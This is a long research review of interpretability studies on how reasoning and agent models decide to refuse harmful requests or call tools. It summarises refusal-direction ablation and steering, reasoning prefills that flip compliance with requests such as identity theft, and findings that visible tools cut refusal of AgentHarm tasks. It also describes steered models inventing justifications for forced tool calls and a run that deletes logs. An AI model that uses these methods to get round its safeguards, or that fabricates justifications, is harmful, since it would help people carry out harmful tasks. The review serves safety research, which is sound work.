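| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this fall comes from calculating the standard deviation over fewer answers. If the reasoning had no influence and the model complied at random one time in ten, the standard deviation would average 0.28 over 25 answers but only 0.17 to 0.19 over 5 (depending on the formula), because a group of five often contains no compliance. That fall of 32 to 38% could account for most of the result in Qwen3-8B.

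It can't account for GPT-OSS-20B, or for the most striking individual prompts, where the text of the reasoning trace determines whether the model refuses. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B received a request about identity theft, two of its five traces led to full compliance in all ten answers sampled from each, and the other three led to refusal in all ten.

However, a complete reasoning trace often ends by stating the decision. GPT-OSS-20B tends to write that it must refuse, so a refusal after that statement is unsurprising. A harder test uses only the reasoning written before any conclusion.

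### What the opening sentence changes

Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore kept only the first sentence of a trace and had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write the rest, 15 times per sentence. For the identity theft request, the average score was 0.98 after an opening in which the model is "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 after one in which "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft." The prompt contained the same request, with the same evidence of harm, both times.

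Yamaguchi and colleagues call such sentences semantically very similar, but their examples show a pattern. Of the 28 openings they print for six requests, nine state that a user, or someone, is asking for the harmful thing, and each averages 0.07 or less. Fourteen take up the task in the first person, as a problem for the model to solve, and their averages range from 0.18 to 0.99. The other five are harder to classify. So the opening seems to matter because it presents either a requester the model can refuse or a problem with no requester. This interpretation rests on 28 examples that the team chose for other reasons, and nobody has tested it directly.

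The same sentences have broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although the Llama model wrote them. Both models were distilled from R1, so they may have learned the association from it, but the team didn't test R1 itself.

Another experiment suggests that a change at the start of the reasoning has an unusually large effect. *First Token Matters* trained a single artificial token, a vector with no corresponding word, to make the 8B model safer. Placed at the start of the reasoning, the token cut the rate of harmful answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 37.3% to 2.2%. With a token trained on the same data but placed at the front of the prompt, the rate was 41.9%. The token at the start of the reasoning also raised the rate of wrong decisions on a test of over-refusal from 5.2% to 11.6%, so some of the gain comes from general caution.

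In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settles gradually, and no single sentence has this much influence on average. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the model's reasoning can still push it toward or away from refusing.

### Ablation works less well than in chat models

If the written reasoning carries part of a refusal, ablating one direction in the hidden states should remove less of the refusal than it does in a chat model. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed refusal directions from harmful or borderline requests that the model either consistently refused or consistently answered. They took one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the average over all the reasoning tokens, then ablated each on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse.

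Ablation raised average compliance scores to between 0.29 and 0.89, and the team judges the method less reliable in these models than in chat models. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ablating the reasoning direction gave 0.89 and ablating the prompt direction gave 0.29, so refusal in this model may be represented mostly in the reasoning. That pattern doesn't generalise, because ablating the prompt direction had the slightly larger effect in the other three models. The two directions have a low cosine similarity in all four models, but this doesn't show that the refusal direction rotates between prompt and reasoning, because the two come from different sets of examples as well as different segments.

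Ablation also did more damage than in chat models, where Arditi and colleagues had found almost no loss. Scores on mathematics, science and general reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the prompt direction left 40% of the reasoning traces unfinished, some of them stuck in loops or full of gibberish. The refusal direction may overlap with something the model needs for reasoning in general. Some of the extra damage may also come from the length of the reasoning, which gives a small disturbance more chances to compound.

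These models could write new reasoning under ablation, so the weaker effect isn't further evidence that existing reasoning text preserves a refusal. When Yang, Meier and colleagues let R1-Distill-Llama-8B rewrite its reasoning, steering from the end of the prompt produced 94% compliance, though ablating a prompt direction in the same model scored 0.29. Their direction also contains harmfulness, and steering can push a state well past neutral, whereas ablation only removes a component. The choice of direction and intervention matters at least as much here as the difference between chat and reasoning models.

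### Does early readability leave the text anything to do?

Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome from the first reasoning token with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. That figure comes from comparing different prompts, most of which are clear-cut, so the later text may still affect the outcome. The identity theft openings all start with "Okay", so the hidden state at that token is the same, and a probe there has to make the same prediction for runs that end in opposite ways.

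A simple model shows how much room this leaves. Let a share $t$ of prompts be toss-ups that the reasoning alone decides, and let the rest divide equally between certain refusal and certain compliance. A perfect probe of the prompt ranks everything correctly except one toss-up against another, where it can only guess:

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{t^2}{2}$$

With $t=0.4$ this is 0.92, so an AUROC in the range Ri and colleagues found is compatible with the reasoning deciding the outcome for 40% of prompts. The real share is probably lower, since real probes are also imperfect for other reasons. When Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, 70 to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

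Even when a model's answer can be predicted before it starts reasoning, the answer may still depend on the written reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small chat models on yes-or-no questions, including whether a sentence contains an anachronism. On that task, a probe applied just before the reasoning predicted the answer almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 or higher in all five models). Yet replacing the reasoning with a misleading version changed more than half of the correct answers in every model. Deleting the reasoning changed 20% or fewer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need it to reach their answer.

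So the two findings are compatible. The early hidden states predict the answer partly because they also shape the reasoning that the model will read, and the text's influence becomes visible when someone makes the text disagree with those early states. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) finds that decisions to call a tool can also be read from hidden states before the reasoning starts.

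Written reasoning can also override a model's early lean toward refusing or complying, without steering. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning with the first 200 words another model had written for the same harmful request. Words from the least safe model in the family lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's share of safe answers from 57.8% to 45.1%, and words from the safest raised it to 71.2%. Both shifts were about 13 points, so for most requests the starting words probably didn't change whether the answer was safe.

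Inserted thoughts also change the answers of larger models, at least on harmless questions. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a thought about avoiding the most obvious name into the model's reasoning. The share of answers containing that name fell from over 99% to between 26 and 44% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and to 7 to 8% for Qwen3-235B. An explicit decision to leave something out is a stronger influence than most reasoning contains, so these drops are closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect.

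How much the text matters also depends on the difficulty of the case. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) finds that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B often have their final answer early in the reasoning on easy recall questions, but work it out as they reason on hard science questions. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for safety in Qwen3-4B, where inserting flawed reasoning barely moved the internal safety signal in easy cases but shifted it for many steps in hard ones. However, the paper defines hard cases as those where altered reasoning damages the model's performance, so this selection would account for part of the larger shift.

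Training can also change how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, even between models that started out identical. Peng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on prompts that included a flawed start to the reasoning, and rewarded them for recovering. When an unsafe start was inserted at test time, their safety scores were 24% higher than those of models trained by other methods.

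## Tool decisions that can be read before the model reasons

In the run about the October logs, the model reasons first and then calls delete_files. The reasoning may have led to the call, or the model may already have been likely to make it when the prompt ended. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each example contains an ordinary request and usually a list of tools. The right response is sometimes a tool call and sometimes plain text, for instance when a detail is missing or no tool fits.

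Probes were trained on hidden states from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict whether a run would end in a tool call, with a separate probe at each position from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The earliest and latest probes agreed on more than 80% of runs. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same dip and recovery, with less agreement between early and late probes.

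The model can still draw on the prompt's hidden states, so the dip doesn't mean that it lost its decision. The bigger problem is that Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline. Some prompts list no tools, and some BFCL requests fit none of the listed tools, so a classifier given only the text could probably predict many of these outcomes.

The early signal nearly disappears when the decision is harder and the probe is compared with a baseline. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that read only the text. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end, where the model may already have written its conclusion. These figures come from 196 short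 reconstructed exchanges, but on full conversations the early probe modestly beat the text baseline.

Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe at the end of the prompt then reached 0.997. But the next token there is the decision itself, so the probe may only be detecting the token that the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) measured this effect on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified the upcoming mention 96.6% of the time. Another probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same hidden states, was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. (With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and a different task and probe, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming mention.) Detecting the next token can't explain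 the early result of Esakkiraja and colleagues, because the next token in their setup begins the reasoning, whatever the model decides later.

### Steering the call, and the reasoning that follows

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the difference between the average hidden states at the end of the prompt for runs with and without a tool call. They added this difference to runs that would have ended without a call and subtracted it from runs that would have ended with one, using 100 examples each time. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the highest strength.

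| Model and benchmark | No call to call | Call to no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79%, though the lowest rate at full strength is 11%. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

The team took the direction from the model's state before it reasoned, but kept adding it while the model reasoned and wrote its response. The flips therefore show that the direction influences the call at some point in the run, but they don't show that the state before the reasoning determines the call. Steering only the prompt would test this better.

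Qwen3-4B's results without reasoning suggest that reasoning helps determine the decision. On When2Call, the same steering flipped 29% of decisions into calls when the model didn't reason and 62% when it did. If the reasoning only justified a finished decision, it should have made little difference. Steering probably changes the reasoning text, which then pushes the decision further, as Yang, Meier and colleagues found for refusal. Steering also has more tokens to act on when the model reasons, which could explain part of the gap.

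In one example, the user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play the song. With steering, it reasons that the user may want the song, notes that the available function is set_volume, and concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original and sorted the changes into six categories. Among the runs where they agreed on the category, 161 had switched from not calling a tool to calling one. In 156 of these, the steered model either invented support, such as a default value or a wish the user never expressed, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. In the 88 runs that switched from calling a tool to not calling one, the model invented support in only 4 and hedged at length or wavered in most.

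The task accounts for part of this asymmetry. When no tool fits, there is no good reason to call one, so a model that calls one anyway must either make up a reason or leave the problem out of its reasoning. The experiment shows that a model will write a justification for a choice forced on it, but provides little evidence of how often it does the same in ordinary reasoning.

### One direction for calling, others for choosing

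Two groups have isolated a direction for calling a tool, regardless of which tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of coding prompts that differ in one verb. Qwen3-8B calls a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast and computed the direction as the average difference in hidden states over 300 of them, at layer 24 and the decision position. On 200 new pairs, adding the direction turned every text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it turned every call into a text reply.

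*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary questions instead of matched pairs. The team ranked the questions by how likely the model was to open with the tool-call tag, then subtracted the average hidden state of the bottom tenth from that of the top tenth. Steering along this difference moved the call rate from zero to between 82% and 100% in five models. Neither study tests decisions made after reasoning, because Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, and Chen, Siu and colleagues had to bypass the reasoning in models that reason first.

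Choosing among tools involves other directions. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over two or three requests per tool. The difference between two tools' averages gives a direction from one tool to the other. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering along this direction switched the call to the target tool in 56 to 78% of held-out pairs.

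At the last layer, this steering does little more than raise the score of the first token in the target tool's name. In the middle layers of the three models Wu and colleagues examined closely, it switched more calls than a direction that only raises that score, and it kept at least 92% of its switches after they removed the part of the direction aligned with the score. So in those layers the direction affects the choice of tool as well as the next word.

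The decision to call a tool seems largely separate from the choice of which tool to call. When Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%, the calls still went to suitable tools. All the calls on factual questions went to web search, 99% of those on arithmetic to the calculator, and 90% of those on string and date problems to Python.

Showing that a readout captures the model's choice of tool is harder than steering that choice, because the request alone usually makes clear which tool it needs. Wu and colleagues found that a text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did on one benchmark. They then shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changes the model's choice while the request stays the same. In Gemma 3 4B, the tool read from the hidden state matched the model's choice under the same order 172 times and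 its choice under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 in Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B, a difference too small to pass the test the team had set in advance. In Qwen and Llama, the readout may reflect which tool the request needs more than which tool the model will choose.

### How far the directions transfer

If a model represents the decision to call a tool the same way everywhere, a direction from one setting should work in another. Such directions work well across tools. Chen and colleagues took their direction from prompts with search, a calculator and Python, then used it to suppress calls to six new tools, including e-mail, translation and a database. For five of the six, it lowered the probability of a call more than a direction computed for that tool alone did. The direction Gong and colleagues took from coding prompts, once rescaled, controlled every decision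 they tested about web search, database queries and e-mail in Qwen3-8B. In Granite-3.3-8B, the success rate was only 43%. Each of these models opens every tool call with the same tag, so some of the transfer may come from making that tag more or less likely.

Long conversations are a stricter test because the decision comes after earlier messages, calls and tool results. Gong and colleagues applied their directions to τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, without refitting or rescaling them. Qwen3-8B had 16 to 43 tools in these tasks and up to 15,690 tokens of context.

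| Model | Text replies turned into calls | Calls turned into text replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.0% | 91.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 45.0% | 95.5% |

Random directions of the same length never induced a call and suppressed at most 17.3% of calls. So the direction for calling carries over to later decision positions, though it loses much more of its effect in some models than in others. Qwen3.5-4B's direction came from conversations in the same benchmark, so an unfamiliar setting can't explain the 7.5% for that model.

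A low rate may also mean that the push was too small rather than in the wrong direction. On requests without an explicit command, such as "I haven't gotten to ... yet", subtracting Granite's direction suppressed 35.5% of calls, and making the push half as large again suppressed 88.5%. (A random direction at the higher strength suppressed 27.5%.)

The directions for choosing a tool transfer less well. In stored conversations from τ-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, Wu and colleagues switched 31 to 43% of calls. Renaming the tools weakened the effect, and a direction from one model family failed in another. Steering at the last layer also can't switch between tools whose names start with the same token, such as get_weather and get_news, because it changes only the first token of the call.

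Probes can fail to transfer even when the decision is still readable. Mendi and Bent trained a probe on short exchanges, and it performed near chance on full conversations, but probes trained on the full conversations could read the decision after the reasoning.

For an agent that reasons, the most relevant question is whether a direction found before the reasoning transfers to the point just before the call, and none of these experiments isolates that transfer. Esakkiraja and colleagues' early and late probes agree, but that doesn't settle the question, because each probe has its own direction.

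### A default to call, and what suppresses it

Gong and colleagues also studied how the decision forms. When the system message contained only the template for writing a call, Qwen3-8B began with a tool call almost every time, whatever the verb. When it also contained role instructions and tool descriptions, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for verbs they considered neutral, such as "handle", and 0.004 for verbs such as "discuss". They conclude that the prompt makes calling a tool the default, and that "discuss" suppresses this default while "write" changes it little.

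To find what suppresses tool calls, the researchers broke down the output of layers 20 to 23 into features, small components that each respond to a particular kind of text. Features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the contrast as those more active on "write" prompts. One of the "discuss" features makes words such as "none" and "neither" more likely. Switching off the five strongest suppressors raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off randomly chosen suppressors from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%.

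Suppression is clearly part of the mechanism, but how large a part depends on the baseline. The neutral verbs were "consider", "handle", "take", "use" and "process", most of which imply some action. When the task was given without a verb, the model called the tool 32.3% of the time. From that baseline, "write" raised the rate to 100% and "discuss" lowered it to 0%, so verbs seem to promote tool calls as well as suppress them.

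The effect of a verb also depends on the tools available. When the user's verb was "review", the model called a tool that wrote files in 4% of cases and a tool that submitted reviews in 100%. The model seems to respond to whether the tool can do what the user asked, which depends partly on the verb.

### Needing a tool and calling one

A model can register that it needs a tool without calling one, just as it can recognise harm without refusing. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked four models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. The models' calls didn't match this need in 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual questions. Probes could often read both the need and the upcoming call from the hidden states, but the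 probe directions for the two were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the end of the prompt.

This geometry may only restate the mismatch that Cheng and colleagues use it to explain. They found that Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 76% of the arithmetic problems where it needed one and 45% of those where it didn't. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 26% and 14%. When calls depend this weakly on need, a probe trained to predict need and one trained to predict calls will tend to point in different directions anyway. The need probe may also pick up surface features such as the length of the expression. Still, when the team used it to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

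All these experiments use ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, coding, trivia and customer service. In the October logs run, a direction like the ones above could show that the model is about to call delete_files. But its reading would be the same whether or not the model also represented the risk of destroying evidence, unless representing that risk changed the decision to call.

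## The same harmful request in conversation and with tools: eight open models

Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven tested whether tools change what a model refuses. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in conversation and with tools, then compared the models' behaviour and hidden states. The requests come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks that supplies the functions needed to carry out each task. One task is to copy all the user records from an unsecured database and leave no trace, and the functions supplied for it include one for deleting access logs.

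The study takes hidden states from the decision position at the end of the prompt, so it compares a model about to answer with a model about to call a tool. It doesn't examine the tokens of the tool call.

### Five versions of each request

The wording of the request stays the same in all five conditions. The system prompt, the list of tools and a closing instruction change:

- **Plain conversation.** The system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", there are no tools, and the closing instruction asks for an answer in prose.
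- **Agent framing.** The system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that should issue tool calls where it can, but there are still no tools.
- **Tools visible, neutral prompt.** The prompt lists the task's functions and seven general tools, such as one for sending e-mail. The system prompt no longer urges the model to call them, and the closing instruction still asks for prose.
- **Tools visible, urging prompt.** This is the same, except that the system prompt again urges the model to issue calls.
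- **Instruction to call.** The closing instruction now tells the model to carry out the request with its tools.

The team wrote three versions of each closing instruction and sampled eight responses to each. The table gives the refusal rates for three models.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conversation | 94.1% | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Agent framing | 96.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
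| Tools visible, neutral prompt | 55.1% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Tools visible, urging prompt | 39.5% | 73.0% | 85.0% |
| Instruction to call | 9.6% | 29.5% | 78.0% |

In conversation, the three models refuse at almost the same rate. When instructed to call the tools, one refuses about a tenth of the requests and another refuses more than three quarters. Refusal falls in all eight models, by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B).

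Agent framing alone changed refusal rates by between −2.4 and +8.2 percentage points, so it isn't the cause. The largest rise was in Llama-3.1-70B, which may refuse more requests of every kind when told to use tools it doesn't have, because its refusal rate on the benign versions of the tasks also rose, from about 25% to 66%.

A large part of the drop appears as soon as the tools are visible, even though the user is still asking for prose. With the urging prompt, this step accounts for between 35% (Qwen3-32B) and 88% (Llama-3.1-70B) of the full drop. With the neutral prompt, it accounts for 23 to 62%. The neutral prompt gives a better estimate of the effect of visibility alone, because the urging prompt itself asks for a tool call.

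### Scoring changes when the tools appear

In the two conditions without tools, Rodríguez and colleagues use another language model to judge whether each reply is a refusal. When tools are visible, they instead check whether the model calls the task's functions. The biggest change in behaviour therefore coincides with a change in how they measure it.

The resulting errors could make the reported drop too small or too large. A harmful answer in prose contains no call, so if it counts as a refusal, the true drop is larger than the reported one. But many tasks begin with a harmless step. In one, the model has to book a hotel before telling clients where to collect drugs. A model that searches for hotels might still refuse to send the messages, so counting the search as compliance could overstate the drop.

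The team checked the second possibility by letting runs continue for several turns and counting those that ended in a refusal. In seven models, this rate was within about 7 percentage points of the single-turn rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, 31.6% of runs ended in a refusal, compared with 7.5% in the single-turn test on the same requests. The table therefore somewhat exaggerates the drop in refusals for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest in the table, though a drop from 94% to about 30% would still be very large.

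The models' hidden states also change when tools appear, and scoring can't explain that change. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a harm direction, which they call a refusal direction, from chat prompts and kept it fixed while they added the parts of an agent's prompt one by one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction separated harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat. The AUROC was still 0.891 after they added a role description and instructions for using tools, but fell to 0.740 with the tool descriptions. It also fell most at this step in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, to 0.786 and 0.815. On chat prompts padded to about the same length, it stayed at or above 0.867 in all three models.

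The format of the descriptions seems to matter more than their content. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the JSON descriptions as plain text with the same information, the AUROC in Llama recovered to 0.885. When they kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, the AUROC reached only 0.776.

### Two directions for harm

Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from conversation and another from the condition where the model was instructed to call a tool, then tested each on new requests in both settings. The table gives the results at the deepest layer they measured.

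| Model | Cosine between the two directions | Conversation direction, AUROC in conversation | Conversation direction, AUROC with tools | Tool direction, AUROC with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.26 | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.820 |
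| Gemma-4-12B | 0.25 | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.22 | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.71 | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 |

The conversation direction reaches an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913 with tools, and the tool direction reaches 0.732 to 0.941 in conversation. So the harm signal is still present when the model has tools. It is less certain that the signal represents harm itself, because the requests use the same words in both settings and a direction that had picked up on the topic would transfer just as well. The paper reports no text-only baseline to check for this.

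The directions computed in conversation and with tools differ, with cosines of 0.22 to 0.71 between them. Two directions computed from separate halves of the requests in a single setting have cosines of 0.94 to 0.99, so noise can't account for the difference.

Fitting a second direction helps to distinguish a rotated signal from a weaker one. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B, the tool direction recovers 60% and 76% of the AUROC that the conversation direction loses, which points mainly to rotation. In Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Ministral-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, it recovers nothing, which looks more like a slightly weaker signal. This comparison can miss some rotation because a difference of averages isn't the best possible classifier. Pan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B are similar: a direction fitted on agent prompts reached 0.834, recovering half of the loss.

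In Llama-3.1-70B, the conversation and tool directions are 75 degrees apart, yet both reach an AUROC of about 0.89 with tools, so the cosine is a poor guide to what a direction can detect. If requests scattered equally in every direction, the conversation direction would capture only 26% of the separation between harmful and benign requests and reach an AUROC of about 0.62. For the two to do equally well, requests must scatter about four times as widely along the tool direction as along the conversation direction. Much of the angle therefore comes from something that varies a lot between requests but doesn't help to separate harmful ones from benign ones.

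One possible explanation is that the model's states reflect the output it is about to write. With tools, the model usually responds to a benign request with a tool call but writes prose when it refuses, so the difference between harmful and benign states includes the difference between a tool call and prose. In conversation, it writes prose in both cases. This would affect the later layers most, and in most of the models the cosine falls with depth. It would also explain why GPT-OSS-20B, which begins with reasoning in both settings, has the highest cosine.

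A smaller experiment complicates this explanation. The team built 250 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset about disclosing private information, and asked the models to send someone a third party's secrets. Refusal again dropped in most models. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing 99.6% of the requests to 0.4%. GPT-OSS-20B went from 34.0% to 29.6%, a change within the margin of error, and its cosine was only 0.43, well below those of the two Gemma models.

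If the angle between the directions caused the drop, models with lower cosines should lose more refusals. On AgentHarm, the correlation between cosine and refusals lost is about zero across the eight models (−0.03), and Gemma-4-12B loses the fewest refusals despite having one of the lowest cosines. In the privacy scenarios, the correlation is −0.79. Eight models from five families are too few to tell from either result whether the angle causes the drop.

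### What a low cosine can't show

Rodríguez and colleagues take the separate directions as part of their evidence that models process harm differently in conversation and with tools. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that inference. They computed eleven refusal directions in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only chat. Each direction is the difference between benign requests and one kind of request that a model should decline, such as hate speech, requests for unqualified legal advice or questions that leave out necessary information.

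The cosines between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some are near zero. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction for incomplete questions has a cosine of −0.06 with the one from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Yet adding either direction at full strength made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 94% of benign ones, up from half of each. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. The model called the request immoral when steered along one direction and replied that it didn't understand when steered along another.

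Differences between the directions are hard to see when adding any of them makes the model refuse nearly everything. When they were added at a lower strength, Gemma refused between 47% and 100% of benign requests, depending on the direction. Removing the directions shows their differences more clearly than adding them. Removing any one of the eleven reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, while removing directions built from all eleven categories reversed 46% on average. In Qwen-7B-Chat, however, removing the XSTest direction alone reversed 74%.

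Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to a core of internal features that all the directions share. Two directions can have a low cosine and the same effect if they share the part that later layers use. For example, if the harm direction were proportional to (1, 2) in conversation and (1, −2) with tools, their cosine would be −0.6, but adding either would have the same effect if later layers used only the first coordinate.

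*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument formally. It also compares pairs of steering directions for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. The cosines between paired directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet both directions in each pair had nearly the same effect on the trait. Some of that agreement may only mean that neither direction had much effect, which is the simplest explanation for pairs with negative cosines.

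A cosine near zero between two directions doesn't show that they are independent either. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating one refusal direction changes how strongly a model represents a second, perpendicular direction, because later layers mix the two.

The cosines of 0.22 to 0.71 show that the average difference between harmful and benign requests points in a different direction when the model has tools, but not that a different mechanism produces the refusal. A more direct test would add each setting's direction in the other setting, at several strengths, and compare the refusals.

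### The neurons that write the harm signal

Rodríguez and colleagues have evidence of a difference between conversation and tool use that doesn't depend on an angle. Each neuron in a model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activity. In four consecutive late layers, the team measured how far each neuron pushes the state along a harm direction shared by both settings, and how much that push differs between harmful and benign requests.

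The resulting profile of contributions is very stable within a setting. In the seven dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, the rank correlation between profiles from separate halves of the requests is 0.96 to 0.98. Between conversation and tools, the correlation is only 0.11 to 0.45. Each neuron always adds the same vector, so a rotated signal would come from a different mix of active neurons.

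The team then selected the neurons that contribute more in one setting than in the other and fixed their activity at its average for benign requests. In all seven dense models, fixing 800 or more of a setting's own neurons lowered the final harm reading in that setting more than fixing the other setting's neurons did, and more than fixing random neurons with similar overall contributions. With 8,000 neurons, the advantage over the other setting's neurons averaged between 0.31 and 1.58 standard deviations with tools, and between 0.73 and 2.48 in conversation. With 200 neurons, the two Qwen models showed no clear advantage with tools.

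This partly answers the objection from Joad and colleagues. Different neurons supply the harm signal in the two settings, so the low cosines aren't only a matter of geometry. But the experiment measured the harm reading, and the team didn't test whether ablating these neurons changes refusal. The two sets of neurons could still control refusal through the same mechanism. The selection also favours this result, because the team chose neurons for their contribution to the harm signal a few layers before the final reading. Testing on new requests rules out chance, but it doesn't remove this overlap between the selection criterion and the measurement.

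The same experiment with attention heads gave inconsistent results. In 8 of 28 comparisons in the dense models, the other setting's heads lowered the harm reading more than the setting's own heads did, and in 6 of 28, random heads did. Other heads may compensate when a few are missing, so this is weak evidence that the two settings share their heads. But it does mean the separation holds for neurons and not for the whole network.

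### A higher bar for refusing

The most important comparison is between refusal rates at equal harm readings. Rodríguez and colleagues placed the requests from both settings on one harm axis and plotted the refusal rate along it. In conversation, the rate is high almost everywhere. With tools, it is low for the less harmful requests, then rises steeply. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate is 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation, depending on the model. The gap is smaller among the most harmful third, but still large in Llama-3.1-8B.

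The team defines a model's threshold as the reading at which it refuses half the time. The threshold is higher with tools in all eight models. In five of them, every harmful request has a reading above the conversational threshold, so the threshold's exact value is unknown. This is the case in which the information is present in the model but affects its refusals differently with tools.

In the dense models, giving the same request with tools lowers its harm reading in 81 to 100% of cases. The whole hidden state moves, and the shift along the harm direction is no larger than the shift along a typical random direction. This offset could still reduce refusal if later layers use the harm coordinate, however far the other coordinates move. But the offset alone can't explain a gap in refusal between requests with equal readings. Correcting for it would raise the readings with tools and widen the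 gap.

The harm reading also partly reflects refusal. At the decision position, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions is 76 to 97% of the highest value that noise allows. This overlap should make the two curves more alike, so it doesn't explain the gap either.

A more serious alternative explanation is that some conversational refusals have nothing to do with harm. AgentHarm's requests ask for actions, which a model without tools can't perform. The team excluded replies that cite only a missing ability, but under the same rule the models still refused 23 to 61% of the benign versions in conversation. Refusals unrelated to harm would occur at every harm reading and make the conversational threshold look lower than it is.

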